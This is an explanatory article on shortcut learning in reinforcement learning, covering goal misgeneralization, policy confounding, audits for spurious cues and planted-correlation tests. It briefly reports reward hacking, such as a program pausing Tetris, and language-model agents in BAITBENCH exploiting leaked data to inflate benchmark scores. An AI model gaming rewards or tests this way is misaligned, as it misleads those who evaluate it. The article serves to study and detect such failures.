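# Shortcuts in reinforcement learning: how agents exploit spurious correlations, and how to test whether an agent ignores them

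## Why high reward does not show which rule an agent learned

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. A shortcut is a way of earning that reward without following the rule the designers intended. The program relies instead on an incidental regularity of its training tasks, such as an object that always stands in the same place, and nobody notices until the regularity breaks. Researchers have produced shortcuts in simulated mazes and video games, and *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports one in language-model agents, which searched the web on mathematics questions because a certain piece of text was present.

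### The parts of a task

The *agent* is the program that acts, and the *environment* is what it acts on. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, such as a picture of a maze, and takes an *action*, such as a move to the left. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens, and the sum of these rewards is the *return*. Training aims to find the policy with the largest expected return (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the starting position to success or a time limit.

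The mazes in Brown and Young (2026), *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, are typical. The agent sees a 128-by-128-pixel image of an 8-by-8-cell maze and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of −0.1, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the agent has not reached the goal.

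Each episode in that study takes place in a new maze. A *level* is a concrete instance of a task, such as one of these mazes, with its own layout and objects. The *training distribution* determines which levels appear in training and how often. Designers vary the levels because they want a policy that also works in mazes it has not seen. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual check using Procgen, a suite of games whose levels a program generates from a seed number. Experimenters train a policy on a fixed set of 200 levels and then measure its performance on the full range of levels the generator can produce.

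### A box in the corner

Suppose an agent must reach a box in a maze. It earns a reward of 1 for touching the box and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends when it touches the box or reaches a time limit. The designers generate 100 training levels with different walls, and in 98 of them the box is in the top-right corner. This could happen by accident if the agent starts in the bottom left and the placement routine prefers cells far from the start.

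The *intended rule* is to go to the box. A rival rule is to go to the top-right corner, wherever the box is. Assume for now that an agent following either rule always reaches its destination. The box-seeking agent then succeeds in all 100 levels. The corner-going agent succeeds in the 98 levels where the box is in that corner, and in either of the other two if the box happens to be on its route. The two agents' success rates therefore differ by at most two percentage points.

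In practice, even that two-point difference can disappear, because real agents sometimes get stuck. An agent that seeks the box but gets stuck in three levels scores 97%, which is lower than the score of a corner-going agent that never gets stuck. A score of 98% is therefore not evidence that a policy is 98% right, since an agent that ignores the box but navigates mazes very well could get the same score.

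If the box stands in the corner in all 100 levels, the two rules can produce the same moves, observations and rewards, and the training procedure has no other information to tell them apart. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of a network's parameters both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which setting training produces depends on chance, such as the random initial parameters, and on the model's *inductive biases*, its built-in tendencies to favour some solutions over others. Other rules would also earn full reward, such as "go to the box if it is in the upper half of the maze, otherwise go to the corner".

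Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) they trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner of its maze. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. (They found much the same with a coin at the end of a platform-game level.)

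Full reward does not show that an agent has learned the shortcut, because the box-seeking rule earns full reward too. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore goes too far when it asserts that standard agents exploit any feature correlated with reward. Better feedback would not necessarily show which rule an agent learned. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for systems trained to answer questions honestly. No feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback in training is perfect. A system that gives the answers its human evaluators would judge true can match an honest one on every training question.

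### Cues, causal factors and distinguishing levels

The position of the box is the *causal factor* in this example because reward depends on it. The corner is a *cue*, which means it is correlated with the causal factor in training but does not produce reward. The link between them is a *spurious correlation*, one that holds in training but can break elsewhere. The corner never moves, so the correlation is across cells, with the top-right cell far more likely than any other to hold the box. A policy that relies on the cue instead of the causal factor has taken a shortcut.

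Whether a correlation is spurious depends on what the designers want. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it links the target to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended way of solving the task. If the designers had wanted a robot that parks in the top-right corner, the corner would be the causal factor and the box would be the spurious cue. The mazes could stay the same, and the training rewards would be identical because the box is always in the corner. Anyone testing for a shortcut therefore has to state the intended rule first, because it cannot be inferred from the levels.

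Telling the rules apart requires a *distinguishing level*, in which following the cue and following the intended rule lead to different outcomes. The term comes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), whose running example is again a mouse, a piece of cheese and a corner. The paper calls the rival goal, reaching the corner, the proxy goal. It defines a level as distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best attainable return on the true goal by more than a margin the experimenter chooses. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.

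Moving the box is not always enough to meet this definition. If the box stands halfway along the only corridor to the corner, a corner-going agent runs into it and collects the reward. In an open room, there may be several equally short routes to the corner, with the box on only one of them. The level then exposes only the corner-going agents that take another route. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore speak of levels that are "possibly" distinguishing.

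The two-point bound from the box example generalises easily. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and scale the return so that it lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the cue perfectly loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so on average it falls at most α behind the best policy. In the box example α is at most 0.02. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about what training can and cannot guarantee.)

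### Fresh levels of the same kind do not help

Testing the corner-going agent on new levels can expose the shortcut only if some of those levels place the box outside the corner. If the same generator produces them, each has about a 2% chance of doing so. The probability that every box is in the corner is then 67% for 20 new levels and still 13% for 100. Such a test is useful for checking whether a policy can handle unfamiliar walls, but it may provide almost no evidence about whether the agent learned to go to the box or to the corner.

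*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the same thing with an image classifier. A small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images that kept this arrangement but guessed randomly on images that broke it, because it had learned location instead of shape. A rule that counted white pixels would also have worked on the images that kept the arrangement, since the moons were smaller.

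That paper made "shortcut learning" a common name for a phenomenon researchers had already studied under other names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. The latter is named after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They also recount a story about rats that appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite having poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour.

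### Seeing and doing

Changing the maze controls for odour better than watching more rats would have, because a spurious correlation may not be a coincidence. An external variable may produce it, as Ye, Zheng and colleagues note in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024). A *confounder* is a common cause of two things that makes them go together although neither affects the other, and it is often hidden from whoever examines the data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that learned to detect pneumonia partly from a metal token visible in chest X-rays. The token identified the hospital, and pneumonia rates differed between hospitals.

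In a variation on the box maze, the level generator has a hidden theme setting with two equally common values. Theme A makes the floor blue and puts the box in the top right, while theme B makes the floor grey and puts the box in the bottom left. Someone who only observes the levels will find that the box is in the top right whenever the floor is blue. But if every floor is painted blue and nothing else in the generator changes, the box is in the top right only half the time, because its position depends on the theme, not the floor colour.

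Painting the floor is an *intervention*, meaning that the experimenter sets a variable instead of observing it. In the standard notation, laid out in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026), P(y | x) is the probability of y when one sees x, and P(y | do(x)) is its probability when one makes x happen. In the painted maze, P(y | x) is 1 and P(y | do(x)) is one half. Friedl and colleagues represent every shift in an environment's distribution as an intervention. A test for shortcuts is also an intervention, in which the experimenter moves the box and keeps the policy as it is. Running more episodes from the original generator would only give a more precise estimate of P(y | x).

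*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that much of the machine-learning literature uses "confounder" more loosely, to mean the shortcut feature itself. Here, that would be the floor colour rather than the theme.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of memory in language-model agents, lists selection as another source of spurious correlation, besides common causes. Two independent variables become correlated when one looks only at cases selected on the basis of both. Suppose a generator places the agent and the box independently at random, and the designers then discard every level that takes a scripted solver more than 30 steps. In the remaining levels, the box tends to be near the agent's starting position, so searching nearby becomes a decent strategy.

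An agent's own behaviour can create the correlation. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained agents in a T-shaped maze that showed a green or purple signal only at the start. Going to the goal of the same colour gave a reward of 1, and going to the wrong one gave −1. An agent that has settled on one route for green and another for purple no longer needs to remember the signal, because its location reveals which colour it saw. When the experimenters added a patch of ice that made the agents slip from one route to the other, performance dropped. Searching the level files would not have revealed this correlation, because it arose only once the agents had a fixed habit.

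### When the reward is right

The reward function in the box maze is correct, since it rewards the agent for reaching the box wherever the box stands. A misspecified reward is a separate fault. Suppose the designers, knowing where the box usually was, had instead rewarded the agent for reaching the top-right corner. The trained agent might look just the same, and it would still go to that corner if someone moved the box to the bottom left. It would then receive a reward of 1 under the misspecified function but 0 under the correct one. Langosco and colleagues make this distinction. A misspecified reward gives a high score to behaviour nobody wanted, whereas the agents in their experiments scored poorly on the reward they had trained on.

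Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the experimenters substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe the reward. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. When the experimenters instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is a *capability failure*, in which the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal.

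Papers classify *reward hacking* differently. Geirhos and colleagues count it as a kind of shortcut learning, and cite a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) treats it separately from goal misgeneralization, and describes it as doing well by a proxy reward and poorly by the true one. The broader usage makes some sense, because reward hacking and shortcuts learned under a correct reward both let an agent score well in training without doing what its designers wanted. But they need different fixes. If the reward function rewards reaching the corner, more varied levels will not help, because it will still reward reaching the corner in the new levels. An agent that learned a shortcut under a correct reward needs levels in which the cue fails, which rewriting the reward function will not provide.

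The reward itself can also be wrong during a test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels, but they concede that real reward functions may go wrong in these rare cases. An evaluator who moves the box should therefore first check that touching it in its new place gives a reward of 1. If the reward code compares the agent's position with the coordinates of the corner instead of those of the box, an agent that goes to the corner will earn full reward in the altered level, and an evaluator who looks only at the score will pass it.

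## Finding the cues an agent could exploit

An evaluator won't know to move the box out of the corner until they notice that it is always there. This is easy to see in a maze with one box, but a larger simulator may set dozens of variables for each level, and some correlations between them arise only while an agent is acting. Auditing the task helps to find the likely cues and roughly estimate how much reward an agent could get by exploiting each one.

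### Auditing a simulated task

The audit has four steps:

1. List every variable the simulator sets, including starting positions, time limits and anything it draws on the screen.
2. Generate a large sample of levels, log these variables, and mark the ones that never vary.
3. Look for variables that vary together, both from level to level and in the course of an episode.
4. For each suspect variable, work out how much reward a policy could earn with nothing else to go on.

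How hard it is to make the list depends on the simulator. Kirk and colleagues distinguish environments in which a single random seed determines many choices from "controllable" ones, where researchers set the factors directly. In a controllable environment, the settings file contains most of the list. In a seeded environment, the auditor has to read the generator's code and make it log each choice, because the auditor can't tell from a seed number where anything is.

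CoinRun, the platform game in which Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, generates its levels from seeds. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The agent steers a character past obstacles to a single coin, which gives the only reward. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and a level ends after at most 1,000 steps. The generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number of sections, their size and the frequency of obstacles. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image centred on the character. Two small squares in the upper left corner of the image show the character's horizontal and vertical velocity, and an auditor who listed only the contents of the levels would miss them.

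In CoinRun, the character always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right. Langosco and colleagues add that the coin is always next to a wall, so an agent earns the same reward whether it goes to the coin, goes right or goes to the final wall. The audit needs a separate step for constants because a correlation coefficient is undefined for a variable that never changes, so software that searches the logs for correlations will miss the coin's position.

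Cobbe and colleagues drew their training and test levels from the same distribution. With an unlimited supply of training levels, the better of their two main networks solved about 98% of new ones. But every test level had its coin at the far right, so, as with fresh box mazes from the same generator, this result is little help in telling whether the agent relied on a shortcut. The same paper describes a variant, CoinRun-Platforms, where running right is not enough because several coins are scattered at random across the level.

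The difficulty setting is a confounder. It affects both the number of sections and the frequency of obstacles, so the two are probably correlated. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a driving task with the same structure, in which human activity links daylight to heavy traffic. Other correlations appear only during play, like the one between the two paddles in Pong, so a log of starting positions will not contain them.

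### How much a cue can earn on its own

In a simple task, the last step of the audit can be done with arithmetic. In the maze with two themes, a blue floor goes with a box in the top right and a grey floor with a box in the bottom left. Suppose the agent has time to visit only one corner. A policy that sees the floor but not the box can succeed every time, while a policy that sees neither can succeed at most half the time. Seeing the floor colour therefore raises the best possible success rate by 50 percentage points. The comparison with the blind policy matters because a policy that sees only the cue may score highly just because the task is easy.

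In a more complicated task, the auditor can train an agent that sees only the suspect variable. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, using the game Sonic the Hedgehog. The agent earned reward for moving forward through 47 training levels. They suspected that agents could exploit the scoreboard, which includes a timer. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached a reward of 5,000, the same reward they had trained the ordinary agent to reach.

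In the reverse experiment, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Mean reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, where the standard deviation between runs was 40. The scoreboard-only agent shows that the cue was enough for a high training score. The improvement from covering the scoreboard is better evidence that ordinary agents used the cue and scored lower on unseen levels as a result, although gains of 8% and 11% suggest that the scoreboard was only part of the problem.

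### Timers, memorised actions and postures

A timer is useful in Sonic because the game is *deterministic*, meaning the same actions from the same start always lead to the same result. If an agent plays a level the same way each time, the character is always in the same place when the timer shows 20 seconds. The agent's past actions reveal the character's position equally well.

The Atari games in the Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used benchmark for testing agents, have the same weakness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) demonstrates it with an algorithm called the Brute, which stores the sequences of actions it has tried and repeats the best one so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for improvements. The paper compares the Brute with DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, both without and with "sticky actions", where at each step the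 game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The average scores were as follows.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
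| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN in two of the five deterministic games, but its scores dropped sharply in all five once actions became sticky, while DQN's barely changed. A memorised sequence works only if the game carries it out exactly. If every action in a sequence of 20 differs from the one before, the chance that they all run on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Random starting positions are a weaker safeguard because everything after the start is still deterministic.

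Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) provide a similar check for simulated robots in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*. Their controller moves each joint back and forth in a fixed rhythm and receives no sensor readings. With about a dozen tuned parameters, it performed about as well across five standard locomotion tasks as PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, but worse than SAC, another popular algorithm. An agent can therefore get a large share of the reward in these tasks by relying on time alone.

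Trained agents may use their sensors even when a policy could succeed using time alone. When Raffin and colleagues added noise to one sensor, the PPO and SAC agents performed worse, while the rhythmic controller was unaffected. The trained agents were using a sensor they didn't need, since an SAC agent trained with noise on that sensor learned to do without it. The last step of the audit therefore shows only what a policy could exploit, and finding out whether a particular agent exploits it requires testing that agent.

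An agent's posture can also become a cue. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) trained agents to control simulated robots, then made them take over partway through other agents' successful runs. PPO agents controlling a humanoid robot failed 3.9% of the time in ordinary tests but 81.6% of the time after taking over from other PPO agents. For SAC agents, the failure rate rose from 0.9% to 38%. Videos showed that each SAC agent balanced by holding its upper body in a particular posture, which differed between agents.

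Suau and colleagues interpret this as reliance on features that are informative only because of the agent's own habits. It could also be a capability failure, because an agent that always runs in one posture gets little practice at recovering from others. The failure rates fit either explanation. The problem does depend on the robot, since PPO agents controlling a stable four-legged one failed only 3.5% of the time after taking over from each other.

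### Correlations that the agent's own behaviour creates

In the Frozen T-Maze, the maze with the coloured signal and the patch of ice, the agent's own behaviour creates the correlation. Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding* because the policy acts as the confounder.

The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other goal, and −0.1 for each step. The step penalty encourages it to take a shortest route. The agent observes its location at every step, and its network also receives a stack of past observations, so the signal from the first cell is still available later.

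Early in training, when the agent moves more or less at random, it can reach the upper half of the maze after either signal. Predicting which goal will give the reward then requires both the signal and the location. Once the agent consistently takes, say, the upper route for green and the lower one for purple, location alone is enough to predict the rewarded goal from the second step onwards, as long as the two routes do not overlap.

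The paper defines a *state representation* as the subset of the available variables that the agent keeps. A representation is *Markov* if it is enough to predict the reward and the representation's next value for every possible state and action. In the T-Maze, the smallest Markov representation is the initial signal and the current location. A representation is *π-Markov* if it is enough to predict the same two things for the states and actions that occur under the policy π. Once the agent has settled on its two routes, location alone is π-Markov after the first step, but it is not Markov.

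The distinction between seeing and doing applies here too. Someone who watches the settled agent arrive at the green goal will always see a reward of +1, but someone who places it there will see +1 or −1, depending on the signal. Suau and colleagues call a representation confounded by a policy if observing its variables and setting them lead to different predictions. They prove that a π-Markov representation is always confounded if it uses only some of the variables in a smallest Markov representation.

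The ice shows whether an agent relies on its location instead of the signal. Suppose an agent sees green and then slides from the upper route to the lower one. If it relies on location, it will continue to the purple goal and lose a point, whereas an agent that still uses the signal can go back up. The ice only moves the agent two cells down or up, which it could have done itself in the original maze, so the test does not require it to handle a new kind of place.

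Suau and colleagues trained PPO agents in the maze without ice and evaluated them periodically in both versions, averaging over ten runs. Returns rose in both at first, but the return in the icy maze began to fall after the agents had committed to their routes. The difficulty of the icy maze is unlikely to explain this drop, since the same agents had done better in it earlier.

They also tested where the network relied on the signal by switching it from green to purple in the stored observations, leaving everything else unchanged, and measuring how much the network's action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a strong effect in the top right of the maze, where the agent has to choose a goal. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared and the effect in the first cell had grown, so the network had learned to use the signal to pick a route and then ignore it.

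The same pattern appears in two other test environments. In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other. In training it always starts near the key, so it already has the key when it nears the door. When the experimenters start it near the door, it tries to open the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent sees its row and column at every step, but its usual path stays in the top row. It learns to ignore the row and fails when a diversion forces it into the bottom one. Policy confounding therefore does not depend on hidden information or memory.

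In both examples, the agent drops a variable it needs. An agent can also rely on a variable it does not need, as in Watch the Time, a theoretical example that the paper bases on the Sonic timer. The agent sees its location and a clock as it walks around penalty cells to a goal. If it always follows the same route, the clock alone is enough to choose every action, but the clock is useless to an agent that wanders.

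*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), a follow-up by the first author, measures how strong such a correlation can become. In its version of Key2Door, the agent can see whether it has the key. An agent that moves left or right at random has the key on 83.2% of its visits to the cell beside the door. The figure rises to 93.1% if the agent chooses the best action 60% of the time, 98.2% at 70%, and 99.9% at 90%. An auditor who logs only random play would find a fairly strong correlation but would miss that training makes it almost perfect, so the logs should also include play by a trained agent.

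### Partial remedies

Most of the remedies that Suau and colleagues tried work by giving the agent more varied experience. PPO trains only on data from its current policy, while DQN also trains on older experience stored in a *replay buffer*, including the more random behaviour of its early policies. DQN performed optimally in the original and altered versions of all three environments, but this depended on the size of the buffer. DQN still performed well in the icy maze when the buffer held 100,000 steps, but its return fell when the buffer held only the last 10,000, because these came from near-identical journeys. The other two environments gave similar results.

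Random actions helped in the T-Maze. DQN handled the ice despite a small buffer if it kept acting at random 10% of the time, and replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones stopped its performance there from declining. The same measures helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door.

The figures from *Breaking Habits* suggest a reason. An agent that follows the best policy but chooses randomly between left and right on 20% of its moves still makes the best move 90% of the time, and it has the key on 99.9% of its visits to the cell by the door. This is not a complete explanation, because the two versions of Key2Door differ in some details, but noise does little good if the agent almost never arrives without the key. But adding much more noise can change which policy is best. For example, an agent that sometimes moves at random should stay further from a cliff edge.

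Suau's later remedy changes the weight of each experience in training. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, adjust an action's probability according to a score. One possible score is the *Q-value*, the return expected after taking the action in a given state. Another is the *advantage*, the Q-value minus an estimate of the state's average value. If the network is ignoring the key, this average covers visits with and without it.

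Suppose the agent in Key2Door is acting at random and is beside the door. Moving right with the key has a Q-value of 1, and moving right without it has a Q-value of 0. Training on Q-values rewards the first move and does nothing to discourage the second. The average value of the cell is 0.695, so the advantages are 0.305 and −0.695. The rarer mistake now has the larger effect. In general,

A = (1 − p)(Q − Q′),

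where p is the share of visits to the represented state in which this exact situation and action occur, and Q′ is the average Q-value of the alternatives. As a habit makes one combination more common, p approaches 1 and its weight shrinks. By the time the agent makes the best move 90% of the time, the two advantages are 0.006 and −0.994. Subtracting the average makes no difference to the expected update, so this helps only because real training estimates each update from a limited batch of experience.

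In Suau's experiments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in the original and altered versions of all three environments, while those trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. Yet PPO normally uses advantages, and it had failed in the earlier study. Suau hypothesizes that this is because most implementations rescale the advantages within each batch, which removes the effect. Agents trained with this rescaling did fail in the altered Key2Door. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze. All three environments are tiny and were built to bring out policy confounding, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex ones.

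### What an audit misses

Even logs from several policies may not contain the situation that would break a correlation. In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) tried to learn a causal model of a small grid world from logged play. The agent eats food to stay healthy and collects keys to open chests. In one layout, it has to pick up a key before it can reach the food. When the data came from a random policy, or from one trained on the task's reward, the learned model usually included a false causal link from keys to better health.

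The authors then trained agents to produce data that would expose the model's errors, for example by rewarding them when the model's predictions were wrong. These agents used up their key on a chest and then ate food without holding a key, and the model identified food as the cause more often. Random play would rarely have been enough. If reaching a situation takes 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, a random policy gets there about once in a million attempts.

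The mistaken model relied on the combination of food being present and the agent holding at least one key. An audit that compares variables two at a time can miss such combinations, and checking them all soon becomes impractical, since twenty variables form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

The most serious gap is a cue that nobody thought to list. Song and colleagues found some in Sonic using *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Besides the timer, the maps highlighted seemingly decorative clouds and background textures, which also reveal progress because they move backwards across the screen as the character moves forward. More detailed observations can contain more of these cues. In a simple control problem with 100 relevant inputs, they found that the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number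 of irrelevant inputs.

Saliency maps require a trained agent, so they can only add to the list of cues after a first round of training. The cues they highlight are also only candidates. A highlighted cloud may affect the network's output without changing where the character goes. Removing or moving the cloud shows whether the agent's behavior depends on it.

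## Building a planted correlation into training

A *planted correlation* is a spurious correlation that experimenters build into training on purpose, so they know which feature matters for the task and which one only goes along with it. Suppose an evaluator removes the clouds from Sonic and the agent plays exactly as before. Either the agent ignores clouds, or the test is too weak to reveal that it uses them. Experimenters can find out whether the test works by trying it on a planted correlation, where they already know the answer.

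*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a case where knowing the planted correlation exposed a faulty diagnosis. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book was stacked on top. In the training demonstrations, each motion appeared more often with a certain background colour, which was white for the horizontal pull. When the robot failed in front of a white background, a diagnostic method that compared failed with successful attempts appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book. A second method traced them to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white. Rebalancing the data on that basis raised the success rate to 84%. The robot had learned by imitating demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning, but diagnostic methods can misattribute failures in the same way in either case.

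Experimenters who plant a correlation know what the cue is, but not whether an agent learned to use it. An agent trained with a blue floor under most of the boxes may still have learned to look for the box. To check whether a test can detect reliance on the floor, the experimenter can train one agent that never sees the floor and another that sees only the floor, as in the experiments with the Sonic scoreboard. A good test should show that only the second agent relies on it.

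### Choosing the cue

The agent must be able to observe the cue, and the experimenter must be able to change it without changing anything else. Floor colour is convenient because repainting a floor doesn't alter the walls, the distances or the reward. Song and colleagues designed their synthetic tests this way, changing only the agent's observations and keeping the underlying task fixed. Position is harder to isolate because moving a box out of the corner also changes how far the agent has to walk, which can affect its score whether or not it learned the shortcut.

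Ding and colleagues distinguish two kinds of link. A *distraction* link connects a feature that matters for the task with one that does not, such as the position of a box and the colour of the floor. A *composition* link connects two features that both matter. To open a door, for example, a robot needs to know the door's distance and the handle's height. If near doors always have low handles and far doors have high ones, the robot can infer the height from the distance and ignore the handle's actual position.

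### Choosing how strong the link is

Suppose each of 1,000 training levels is a corridor with a box at the left or right end, and the agent has time to visit only one end. The floor is blue or grey, and the experimenter pairs its colour with the box's position as follows.

| | Box on the left | Box on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Blue floor | 450 | 50 |
| Grey floor | 50 | 450 |

If a, b, c and d are the four counts, read row by row, the correlation is

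φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Every row and column here adds up to 500, so φ = (450² − 50²) / 500² = 0.8. A policy that uses only the floor colour does best by going left on blue and right on grey, which succeeds in 900 levels, or 90%. A policy based on the box's position can succeed in all 1,000. Relying on the floor colour reduces reward only in the 100 levels that break the link.

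With counts of 500, 0, 0 and 500, the correlation is 1 and both policies succeed everywhere. Following the cue therefore never lowers the reward, as in the maze where the box is always in the corner. The table shows some intermediate correlation strengths, with both colours and both positions equally common.

| Levels that fit the link | Levels that break it | Correlation | Best success rate using the cue alone |
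|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 990 | 10 | 0.98 | 99% |
| 950 | 50 | 0.90 | 95% |
| 900 | 100 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 700 | 300 | 0.40 | 70% |
| 500 | 500 | 0.00 | 50% |

An experimenter should report the counts for all four combinations of floor colour and box position, because a single percentage can mislead. With counts of 810, 90, 90 and 10, the floor and the box match in 82% of levels, but the correlation is zero. The box is on the left in 90% of levels with either floor colour, so knowing the colour doesn't help predict where the box is.

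The experimenter should also fix the number of levels that break the link, because a random generator may produce none. Even when such levels exist, the agent may rarely encounter them. If 1% of levels break the link, a random batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing none, so about half of the training updates would not discourage the agent from relying on the cue.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that rare exceptions to the correlation may not be enough to stop an agent from learning the shortcut. Suppose training is only guaranteed to find a policy whose average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels, α, is no larger than ε, training could produce a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly and does badly wherever most levels are distinguishing. The theorem does not establish how likely this outcome is.

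They then varied α from 0.001% to 10% in three small maze tasks, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and trained agents on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution (*domain randomization*). When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents kept going to the corner until α reached about 10%. A task with keys and chests had a similar threshold. In a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough to make agents go to the cheese when the two were apart. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun. *Spurious Tool Use* planted its cues in prompts. The shortcut appeared when at least 80% of the examples with the cue matched the planted correlation and largely disappeared at 70% or less, though each setting had only one training run.

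The strength that produces a shortcut therefore differs from task to task, and an experimenter who tries only one may get an uninformative result. Testing several strengths also shows how much reward an agent will forgo by following the cue. An agent that still follows the floor colour at 900/100 gives up as much as 10 percentage points of success, whereas at 1,000/0 it loses nothing by doing so.

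In *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) planted an imperfect correlation between body and color in simulated control tasks that the agent sees as images. At the start of each episode, the simulator picks one of two bodies, A or B, which differ in details such as pole length and need different control. Body A is blue 95% of the time and green otherwise, and the percentages are reversed for body B. This matches the 950/50 row of the table.

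The experimenters reversed the colours after training. In a task where the agent swings up a pole on a cart, the stronger the correlation had been, the worse their standard agent did after the reversal. The agent also did worse during training. It did not learn the best policy for any of the four combinations of body and colour, and it scored lowest on the two rare ones. A planted correlation can therefore lower both the training score and the test score, and the drop between them then understates the harm.

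### Solvability and the control run

An agent that fails when the cue becomes unreliable may have taken a shortcut, or the level may be impossible without the cue. If the box is invisible and the floor colour is the only sign of its location, every agent will fail once the colour is random. The experimenter has to show that a policy using only the causal factor can succeed. A scripted solver that succeeds without the cue can show this, if it uses only information that the agent also gets.

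Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted shortcuts in three synthetic data-modelling tasks for language-model agents, and only two of the tasks have an honest solution. In one of these, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user, and the value to predict is

y = βᵀx + b + noise,

where x is a list of 50 features, β holds their fixed weights and b is an offset specific to the entity. An honest model can learn the part that depends on the features. A model that looks up the same entity's earlier values also recovers the offset, which improves its score on the public test data but is useless on a hidden test set with new entities.

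The labels in the third task are coin flips, so a model cannot expect more than 50% accuracy without fitting the public labels. This makes exploitation easy to recognise from a score consistently above 50%, but the task cannot show whether an agent would choose the shortcut if it could also score well honestly.

A *control run* trains a second agent in the same way but without the link. In the corridor example, the experimenter can shuffle the floor colours among the 1,000 levels, which leaves the layouts, the box positions and the number of blue floors unchanged. Each of the four counts will then be close to 250. If the control agent succeeds in 92% of the test levels and the linked agent in 30%, the link accounts for most of the linked agent's failures. If the control agent succeeds in only 35%, the levels are hard for agents of this kind.

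Reversing the link does not give a proper control. With counts of 0, 500, 500 and 0, the floor colour predicts the box as well as before, and the agent can learn to go right on blue.

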